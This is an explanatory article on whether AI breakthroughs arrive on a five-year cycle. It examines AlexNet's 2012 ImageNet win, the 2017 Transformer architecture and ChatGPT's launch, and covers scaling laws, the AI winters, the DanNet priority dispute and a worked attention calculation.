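# AlexNet, the Transformer and ChatGPT: do AI breakthroughs arrive on a regular cycle?

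## The three milestones and what "breakthrough" can mean

People often name AlexNet, the Transformer and ChatGPT as the turning points in the recent history of artificial intelligence (AI). AlexNet was an image-recognition program that won a large contest in 2012. The Transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017, was a design for programs that process language. ChatGPT was a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in conversation, which OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. They came about five years apart, and some observers expect another turning point on the same schedule. Calling them milestones does not settle how new each one was, which is disputed.

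### Neural networks, training and scale

All three milestones rest on neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple calculating units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which a computer sets through training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with one example after another, many millions of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes an image network whose first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine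 into faces or objects.

A network's architecture is the design that sets which calculations it does and how they are connected. An architecture has no abilities until someone picks a size, finds data and trains a network with that design. Of the three milestones, AlexNet was one trained network, the Transformer is an architecture that anyone can build on, and ChatGPT is a product, which by 2026 combined several trained models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

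Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is easy to estimate for a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with *N* parameters on *T* tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × *N* × *T* operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years to do them.

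Developers now train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token across a very large body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that people prefer; another rewards answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics or programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. Before 2025, most of the improvement came from scaling up pretraining.

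The case for making it bigger rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the error of each as its "loss". A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. For training compute *C*, used as efficiently as possible, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

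*L* = (*K* / *C*)^0.05

where *K* is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is what the thousand-trillion-operation machine does in a day.) Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and so removes about 11% of it. Working the formula through gives these values:

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
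|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

A thousandfold increase in compute roughly doubles the probability that the model gives to the right token. That gain is small by most standards, but very dependable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended the trend to a hundred times more compute, and the results departed from the formula only slightly, if at all. The exact numbers hold for one collection of web text and one way of splitting it into tokens. The curve must also flatten somewhere, because no model can predict text perfectly. Some versions of the law, such as the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore include a minimum loss, and only the loss above that minimum shrinks with compute. Nobody knows what the minimum is for real text.

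Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports the log-perplexity (another name for the same kind of loss) of the company's models on its internal code. The model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and its successor, GPT-4, about 0.91. OpenAI says that over this drop of 0.08, models went from fluent conversation to making productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and that no one could have predicted the new ability from the loss. Much of the disagreement about breakthroughs arises because the same progress can look gradual when one plots the loss and sudden when one lists the abilities.

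### Three senses of "breakthrough"

People use "breakthrough" to mean at least three things. It can be a jump in measured performance, where a system beats the previous best on some test by an unusually large margin. It can be a method that other researchers adopt, whatever its first scores were. Or it can be a change in public use, when large numbers of people start doing something new with AI.

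Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 3,500 AI models, marks a model as notable if it passes any one of several tests. Three of them correspond closely to the three senses of "breakthrough": the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, more than 5,000 citations, or more than a million monthly users. (High training cost and historical significance also count.) The performance test doesn't require a jump, since a model passes by beating the previous best by any margin. A model can also pass one test without passing the others. Epoch notes that many advances in neural networks shaped later work even though they performed worse than rival techniques when they appeared.

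AlexNet was a breakthrough in performance and in adoption. It won a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, it got 15% wrong and the runner-up 26%, and almost everyone in the following year's contest used neural networks. AlexNet had almost no public users because it was a research entry, not a consumer product.

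The Transformer belongs mainly under adoption. It improved scores in machine translation, its first task, but its importance comes from how widely it spread. Researchers applied it to other language tasks, image recognition and speech recognition, and most leading general-purpose models now use it. GPT-3 was a Transformer, as were most of the models behind the scaling law above. The public noticed little of this in 2017 because an architecture gives ordinary people nothing to use.

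ChatGPT fits the public sense best. OpenAI said in its launch post that it made ChatGPT by further training a model that had finished training in early 2022, so much of the underlying ability had existed for months before the November release. The release made that ability easier to use and available to more people. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had a million users within five days, an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026.

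ChatGPT could arguably be put under adoption too, since it may have changed what researchers worked on. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counted the papers at a major AI conference whose titles mention large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The count was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed, but other strong language models came out in the same years. The method all these papers study is also older than ChatGPT, and more attention to an existing method is different from the adoption of a new one. Senator's short history of the field names the 2012 vision result and the 2017 Transformer as the advances that made current AI possible, and has no matching entry for 2022.

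The three milestones are therefore a contest result, a design and a product launch, and the five-year spacing between them depends on mixing these senses of "breakthrough". Counting only changes in public use would exclude 2012 and 2017. If only performance jumps counted, GPT-3 would be a candidate. It appeared in 2020, in the middle of the second gap, and raised the best score on one test of predicting the last word of a passage from 68% to 86%.

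A defender of the sequence could reasonably reply that the three events are stages of one story: AlexNet showed that large neural networks work, the Transformer gave them a better design, and ChatGPT put them in a form the public could use. But on that account the sequence happened only once, which is weak ground for expecting a fourth event on schedule.

### Booms and winters before 2012

AI had gone through two booms and collapses before the first of the three milestones. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Some early researchers wrote knowledge down as logical rules, while others built neural networks such as the perceptron, a machine from the late 1950s with about 1,000 artificial neurons. Governments funded both approaches generously, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.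 But a 1966 report to the US government had already judged machine translation a failure, and in 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could not compute even some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. In 1973 the Lighthill report in Britain was pessimistic about the whole field. Funding dried up in the first "AI winter", which Senator dates from the mid-1970s through 1980. The next boom came from expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules, which drew around a billion dollars a year in commercial investment by 1985. They proved brittle and expensive to maintain, and the special machines that ran them lost out to cheaper general-purpose computers. A second winter lasted from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Work on neural networks continued, and from 1988 Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio used them at Bell Laboratories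 to read printed and written characters, a technique American banks soon adopted for processing cheques. The cheap computers that had helped to end the expert systems boom later gave neural networks the computing power they lacked, as IEEE Spectrum points out, and the web supplied the data.

The AI winters reflect changes in funding and enthusiasm more than in methods, which kept improving while the funding was gone. They also didn't come at regular intervals, since the first boom lasted well over ten years and the second less than ten.

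### Two questions and three views

The debate about the milestones involves two separate questions. The first is whether breakthroughs arrive at regular intervals, so that the date of the last one helps to predict the next. The second is whether single leaps drive most of the progress or it builds up from many smaller gains. Even if leaps drive most of the progress, they might arrive at random, in which case a long wait since the last one would not help a forecaster predict the next.

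Three views have formed around these questions:

- The rhythm view holds that a breakthrough comes about every five years, and that the next one is due on that schedule.
- The few-leaps view holds that a handful of large advances, the Transformer above all, account for most of the progress but come at irregular intervals.
- The cumulative view holds that growing compute, more data and a steady supply of small improvements do most of the work, much as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (a 2025 article in a newsletter that shares its name with the architecture) describes the gains of the preceding half-decade, and that the milestones mark the moments when people noticed.

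## AlexNet and the 2012 image recognition contest

AlexNet is the easiest of the three milestones to measure, because it competed in a yearly contest with a fixed task and test answers hidden from the entrants. Readers can compare its score with those of its 2012 rivals and with the winning scores from the years before and after.

### The contest

The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, began in 2006. Li wanted images for every noun in English. Her team took the categories from WordNet (a database of words and how they relate), gathered images from the web and paid crowd workers to label them. By 2014 the collection held 14.2 million images in about 22,000 categories, according to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

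The yearly contest began in 2010 and used part of the collection. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and tuned them on another 50,000. They then ran the programs on 150,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

A photograph can show a dog, a sofa and a lamp but have only one label, so each program could name five categories per image. The score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the five. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%, the same as one entry's score in 2014.

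The early winners relied on hand-designed features. Their programs first computed descriptions such as SIFT, which summarises the directions of the edges around a point in the picture, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on them. A team from NEC Labs America and two universities won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%.

### How AlexNet worked

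AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, where Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students of Geoffrey Hinton. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network with eight layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. It worked directly on pixels, taking in a 224 × 224 image with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all.

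The first five layers are convolutional. A neuron connected to every input in the picture would need 150,528 weights. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input only from a small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same set of weights, called a filter. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours and so having 363 weights. The computer slides each filter across the picture four pixels at a time, multiplying and adding at each position. A high result means that the patch matches the filter's pattern, for instance an edge at a certain angle. The whole layer needs only about 35,000 weights, and once the network has learned a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern anywhere in the picture.

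Pooling follows some of the convolutional layers and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This shrinks the data and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. A formula turns the final layer's 1,000 outputs, one per category, into probabilities. Training raised the probability of the correct label, with the same kind of logarithmic loss later used for language models.

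Krizhevsky and colleagues used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), as the function each neuron applies after adding up its inputs. The standard choice was tanh, which levels off for large positive or negative values. Training adjusts weights in proportion to the function's slope, so a neuron on the flat part of tanh hardly learns. ReLU's slope is one for every positive input.

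Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were consumer products made for video games. Graphics cards suit neural networks because they do many multiplications at once, but each of these had only 3 GB of memory. The researchers therefore put half of the neurons on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. Later researchers reached the same accuracy with a small fraction of the computation.

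The network had 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, so it could easily have overfitted, memorising those images without learning anything that applied to new ones. The team reduced this risk in two ways. The first was data augmentation, which makes new training examples from existing ones. The program cut random 224 × 224 squares from each 256 × 256 pixel image and sometimes mirrored them, giving 2,048 versions of every image. It also shifted the colours slightly. The second was dropout. For each training example, the program switched off each neuron in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half, so that no neuron could depend on particular others. At test time all these neurons ran, with their outputs halved.

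### What each part contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of these choices by removing or replacing one at a time. They reported some effects in top-5 error and others in top-1 error, the share of images for which the program's best guess is wrong.

| Part | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | tanh, in a four-layer network on a set of small pictures | Reached 25% training error six times faster |
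| Two graphics cards | One card and half as many filters per convolutional layer | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower, top-1 error 1.7 points lower |
| Normalisation (scaling down a neuron's output when neighbouring filters also respond strongly) | None | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower, top-1 error 1.4 points lower |
| Overlapping pooling neighbourhoods | Separate ones | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower, top-1 error 0.4 points lower |
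| Colour shifts | None | Top-1 error more than 1 point lower |
| Cropping and mirroring | None | Without it, substantial overfitting (no error figure) |
| Dropout | None | Without it, substantial overfitting (no error figure); training takes about twice as many steps |
| Five convolutional layers | Four | Worse whichever layer they removed (no error figure) |

The three parts with a top-5 figure reduced the error by a total of 2.7 points, if their effects can be added at all. AlexNet beat the runner-up by about ten points, so most of the lead must come from things that the team did not express as a change in error, above all from training such a large network on so many pictures. ReLU, cropping and dropout mattered because they made that training possible.

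The evidence for ReLU is weaker than its reputation suggests. The team ranked it the most important feature of the design and wrote that they couldn't have experimented with such large networks without it, but they measured its sixfold speed-up on a much smaller network with much smaller pictures. Dropout has also proved less essential than it seemed in 2012, because later networks had other ways to limit overfitting.

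Krizhevsky and colleagues gave little weight to any single trick. They wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the processors on graphics cards). This is close to the cumulative view, even though their work is the best-known leap in the field.

### The result in 2012

AlexNet's winning top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features. AlexNet's team got this result by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the entire autumn 2011 ImageNet collection, which had far more pictures than the contest supplied. Five networks trained only on the contest's images had a combined error of 16.4%, and a single one had an error of about 18%.

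The fairer comparison is therefore 16.4% against 26.2%, still a gap of nearly ten points. The gap is too large to be explained by luck with the test images. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated how much each score would vary with a different draw of images, and even their 99.9% range for AlexNet's 16.4% was less than a point wide. A single AlexNet also scored 17.0% on the 2010 test images, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner.

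### Was 2012 the biggest step?

The table gives the winning error for each year. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, who count only entries trained on the contest's own data. The 2015 figure and the numbers of layers come from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which describes the work behind that year's winner. The last two columns are calculated from the errors.

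| Year | Winner | Layers | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | shallow | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | shallow | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 8 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 152 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

The winning error rate fell by far the most percentage points in 2012, but the 2014 and 2015 winners each removed a larger share of the remaining errors than AlexNet did. If entries that used extra training data are counted, AlexNet's cut rises to 41%, just ahead of 2014's, which falls to 40%, and 2015's is still the largest.

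The relative measure is better for this purpose because a program that already gets 93% of images right cannot gain another ten points. On a logarithmic scale, where equal proportional cuts count equally, 2012 accounted for about 22% of the total fall in the error rate between 2010 and 2015, while 2014 and 2015 together accounted for 57%. Changes in the categories make the comparison somewhat less exact for 2010 to 2012, but the dataset stayed the same after that.

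AlexNet does stand out for its lead over its rivals, with 37% fewer errors than the runner-up. The winners of 2010 and 2011 made 16% and 17% fewer errors than their runners-up, and those of 2013 and 2014 made only 9% fewer. AlexNet's team had a method that its rivals lacked, but by 2014 several teams were improving that method in parallel. The closest competitor to GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, was also a deep convolutional network, from Oxford, with an error rate of 7.3%.

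These numbers fit both the few-leaps view and the cumulative view. The change of method in 2012 opened the way to the deeper networks that followed, so it deserves some credit for their gains. But most of the improvement came afterwards, from adding layers and finding ways to train them. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a trained person's error rate on the task is about 5%. ResNet was already below that, so the contest had little left to measure. The winning error rate reached 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers then ended the classification contest.

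### What AlexNet inherited

Few of AlexNet's individual parts were new. Its training method, backpropagation, works out how to adjust each weight, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Several researchers derived the basics in the early 1960s, and the method was running on computers by 1970, according to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020). Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986 by showing that it could teach a network useful internal features. In 1979, the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima built a network of convolutional and pooling layers. By 1989, LeCun's character-reading networks at Bell Laboratories combined this design with backpropagation.

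The training data and the hardware came from outside neural network research. Li's dataset was complete in 2009. In 2007, Nvidia, which made the graphics cards, had released CUDA, a programming system that let people use the cards for things other than graphics. Some researchers argue that the timing of the breakthrough depended mostly on when the data became available.

Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a computer in a bedroom at his family's home, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). Hsu wrote the account for the Computer History Museum, which published the original 2012 program in March 2025 after five years of talks with Google. Google owned the code because it had bought the three researchers' company. Students in Hinton's group had already used graphics cards for speech recognition, with some success, and Krizhevsky had written cuda-convnet, a program that trained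 convolutional networks on a small set of pictures. Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would improve with more data, persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky extended the program to run on two cards and spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever had thought they should do it and Krizhevsky had made it work.

### The network that won contests earlier

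A closely related network, later known as DanNet, had been winning contests for more than a year before AlexNet. Dan Cireșan and others built it in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. It was a deep convolutional network that ran on graphics cards, which made training about 60 times faster, compared with four times faster in a 2006 attempt with shallow networks. In 2011 DanNet won contests in recognising Chinese handwriting and traffic signs. It got 0.56% of the traffic signs wrong, while human test subjects got 1.16% wrong. In 2012 it won two more contests, in dividing images into their parts and in finding signs of cancer in large medical images.

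In *2011*, an essay for DanNet's tenth anniversary, Schmidhuber (2021) argues from this record that DanNet set off the deep learning revolution in computer vision and that AlexNet was a similar network that came later. He also traces ReLU to Fukushima's 1969 work and dropout to a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson, neither of which the AlexNet paper cites. In his view, both techniques helped but were unnecessary for winning, and the only thing that really mattered was making known methods fast on graphics cards. He made an early form of the claim in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), which counts eight contest wins for his laboratory's deep networks by 2012.

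The Toronto team did not hide the connection. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared their two-card design with Cireșan's network, which also had parallel columns, and cited it. Hsu, whose text Hinton reviewed before publication, calls DanNet a milestone and accepts the four wins of 2011 and 2012. The reply is that those contests used smaller datasets and so did not move the field. (Hinton's best-known public answer to Schmidhuber, in 2020, concerned the credit for backpropagation, which Hinton denied ever having claimed to invent.)

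Schmidhuber is right about the order of events, and Hsu doesn't contest it. Schmidhuber counts the first network of this kind to beat its rivals as the breakthrough, while Hsu counts the one that changed what other researchers did. The record supports Hsu about which network had that effect. Even after DanNet had won four contests, none of the other five teams in the 2012 ImageNet classification contest used a deep network. Computer vision researchers tended to regard small collections of digits or tiny pictures as toys, and a leading sceptic had told Hinton that only results on the field's own realistic datasets would convince people.

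Schmidhuber's point about ReLU and dropout is harder to settle. DanNet won its contests without them, but ImageNet had 1,000 categories and needed a very large network. Cireșan's group did not enter it, so nobody knows how DanNet would have done there.

The dispute also affects the five-year spacing. If the milestone is the first deep convolutional network to win a vision contest, it dates to 2011, six years before the Transformer.

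### How fast the field switched

Krizhevsky presented the work at a computer vision conference in Florence in October 2012. Many experienced researchers there doubted that other groups could repeat the result or that it would carry over to other tasks, such as locating objects in a picture. LeCun, who was in the audience, called the work a turning point.

The doubts lasted about a year. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years together, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. The Oxford group, for example, had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with a system built on hand-designed features. Its error rate fell to 15.2% in 2013 with a deep network, and to 7.3% in 2014 with a network of up to 19 layers.

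AlexNet was unusually easy to copy because every competitor already had the data, the graphics cards were consumer products, and Krizhevsky and colleagues had put their code online. Like AlexNet, the 2013 winner, Clarifai, used dropout and averaged the predictions of several large networks.

Methods for locating objects in images changed slightly later. The University of Amsterdam won the first detection contest in 2013 with hand-designed features, and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. By 2014 convolutional networks dominated that task too, and the winning score nearly doubled, from 22.6% to 43.9%. Part of the gain came from more training data. Russakovsky and colleagues ran the same programs on the smaller and larger datasets and found that each addition of data raised scores by one to four points. Amsterdam's better methods added almost six points on the same data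 within a single year.

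## The Transformer paper of 2017

The Transformer beat its rivals by a much smaller margin than AlexNet did. In machine translation it scored a little better than the best existing systems and usually needed much less computation to train.

### Why recurrent networks were slow

In 2017 the leading programs for language were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds what it has retained from the text so far. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the next word:

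*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the word at step *t*, *h*ₜ is the state after that word, and *f* is the same small network at every step. The most popular kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997), adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old information to keep and how much new to store.

This design is slow because the network cannot compute step 50 before it has finished step 49, so it cannot make full use of a graphics card that can do thousands of multiplications at once. It also has a memory problem, because information from an early word must be preserved through every later update. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the new design, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network can connect "bank" with "river" only by working through every word between them, and the more steps a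 connection takes, the harder it is to learn.

Translation made the memory problem worse. From 2014, neural translation programs used an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, helped to design an early version. The encoder passed on a single list of numbers, the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, and let the decoder use the encoder's states for all the words. In their method, called attention, the program scored every source word for relevance before writing each word, turned the scores into weights that add up to one, and used these to average the states.

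They tested attention on translation from English to French. BLEU, the usual measure, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one. With training on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. The older design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the version with attention held steady even beyond 50 words. A conventional system built from many separate parts still scored 33.3, although an attention model trained for longer narrowly beat it on sentences that contained only words the model knew. Attention eased the memory problem, but the encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so training was as sequential as before.

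### One attention step by hand

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. The eight researchers did the work at Google, where Jakob Uszkoreit had proposed using self-attention, in which each word of a sentence draws on the other words of the same sentence. Noam Shazeer proposed the particular form it took:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

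Each word starts as a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard model. The network multiplies it by three tables of weights, set in training, to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how relevant the words are to each other, and the values are what the network then averages. The symbols mean the following:

- *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per word, holding the queries, keys and values.
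- *QK*ᵀ is the table of dot products of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies the matching numbers of two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when they match well. (The ᵀ means that *K* has its rows and columns swapped.)
- *d*ₖ is how many numbers each query and key contains.
- Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total.

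This example uses invented numbers and *d*ₖ = 4 to compute the new vector for "banks" in the sentence "Banks lend money". The query for "banks" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| banks | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| lend | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| money | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |

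The result is the weighted sum of the values:

0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (2, 0) = (1.67, 0.09)

Suppose the first number in a value stands for finance and the second for rivers, though real networks rarely separate meanings so clearly. The vector for "banks" began as (1, 1), which fits either meaning, and ended almost entirely about finance. The network does the same calculation for "lend" and "money", each with its own query, in the same matrix multiplication.

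The division by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently around zero with a variance of one, their dot product has a variance of *d*ₖ, so with 64 numbers a typical undivided score is about 8 above or below zero. With scores that large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one word and its slope is almost zero, which slows learning much as the flat parts of tanh did in image networks. In the small example, leaving out the division would raise the weight on "money" from 0.67 to 0.87.

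### Heads, word order and graphics chips

A single attention step produces one average, which mixes different kinds of relation between words. The standard Transformer therefore runs eight attention steps, called heads, side by side and joins their outputs. Each head has its own weights for making queries, keys and values. It works with vectors of 64 numbers, an eighth of the model's full 512, so the eight heads together need about as much computation as one full-sized step. Uszkoreit's announcement shows a head in an English–French model that linked the word "it" to "animal" in one sentence and to "street" in another. French needs a different pronoun in each case, and Google's translation service did not translate both sentences correctly at the time.

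The attention formula ignores word order: if the words change places, each one still gets the same new vector. Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a position encoding, another list of 512 numbers, to each word's vector at the start:

PE(*pos*, 2*i*) = sin(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/512))

PE(*pos*, 2*i* + 1) = cos(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/512))

Here *pos* is the word's place in the sentence and *i* numbers the pairs of values. The first pair changes quickly from one word to the next and the last pair very slowly, somewhat like the hands of a clock, and together the pairs identify the position. The results were nearly identical when the team let the network learn its position vectors instead of using these fixed waves.

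The full model has an encoder and a decoder with six layers each. In every encoder layer, a small fully connected network with ReLU neurons follows the attention step and processes each word separately. The decoder layers also include attention to the encoder's output, as in the 2014 design. During training the correct translation is already available, so the decoder can process all its words at once, provided that a mask blocks attention to later words. The mask sets the scores of those words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In actual use, the decoder has to write one token after another.

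Training a Transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very well. For a sentence of *n* tokens and vectors of *d* numbers, a recurrent layer needs about *n* × *d*² operations in *n* successive steps. An attention layer needs about *n*² × *d* operations, and the number of successive steps doesn't depend on the sentence's length. With 30 tokens and *d* = 512, attention needs roughly 17 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors and the fully connected part of the layer. This advantage disappears for long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the operations needed for attention but only doubles those for a recurrent layer.

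### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues used two standard tests, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and 36 million for English–French. They trained on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours, and the big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days. The table compares them with the best earlier systems. GNMT was Google's LSTM translator, ConvS2S was a convolutional system from Facebook, and MoE was an LSTM network with a mixture-of-experts addition. An ensemble combines several trained models, as AlexNet's winning entry did.

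| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | FLOP, English–German | FLOP, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

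The gain in translation quality was modest. The big Transformer beat the best ensemble by two points on English–German and by half a point on English–French. The French gain is uncertain, since the version that Vaswani and colleagues published at the conference in December 2017 gives the score as 41.0, which is higher than any earlier single model's score but lower than those of the two best ensembles.

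The savings in compute were larger, though they depend on the comparison. On English–German, the base model beat every earlier system with about a sixth of the compute of MoE, the best earlier single model, and less than a twentieth of the best ensemble's. The big model scored higher than MoE but used slightly more compute. On English–French, the big model used about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single model.

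The team estimated these FLOP figures by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and an assumed speed for each type of chip. For the big model, that is 8 chips × 9.5 trillion operations a second × 3.5 days, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹. The method counts what the chips could have done in that time, so it penalises systems that left them partly idle. That is arguably fair, since keeping chips busy was a main aim of the new design.

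The team also changed one part of the base model at a time and measured the BLEU score on a separate English–German test set, where the unchanged model scored 25.8. With one head instead of eight it scored 24.9, without dropout 24.6, and with two layers instead of six 23.7. Larger models did better, up to 26.4 for the big one. But none of these experiments put a recurrent network through the same training, which included techniques that improved the Transformer's score. One of them, label smoothing (training the model to be slightly less certain of its answers), added half a point. The results therefore show that the model and its training together were better, but not how much of the gain came from attention. Later experiments measured the efficiency gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

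In an early sign of how widely the design would spread, a four-layer Transformer also did well at working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, with almost no tuning for the task. After training on only 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for the best specialised system of the same kind.

### What the Transformer inherited

Like AlexNet, the Transformer consists largely of older parts. Dropout and ReLU were in AlexNet, the shortcuts that add each step's input to its output came from ResNet, and attention between decoder and encoder came from Bahdanau and colleagues. Self-attention had also appeared before 2017.

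Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, gave an LSTM a separate memory slot for each word and let it attend to all the earlier slots. This lowered its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) from 115 to 108 on a standard test of predicting the next word. The network still processed words one at a time.

A few months later, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presented a model without recurrence. Its four researchers, including Uszkoreit, were all at Google. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model used attention to compare the words of the two sentences, and could make all the comparisons at once. It got 86.3% right with 382,000 parameters, the same accuracy as Cheng and colleagues' network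 with 3.4 million. Adding self-attention raised this to 86.8%. The model had little or no information about word order, which led to some odd mistakes. For example, it judged that "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" follows from a sentence about horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog. Such errors would be unacceptable in translation, which is why the Transformer needed position encodings.

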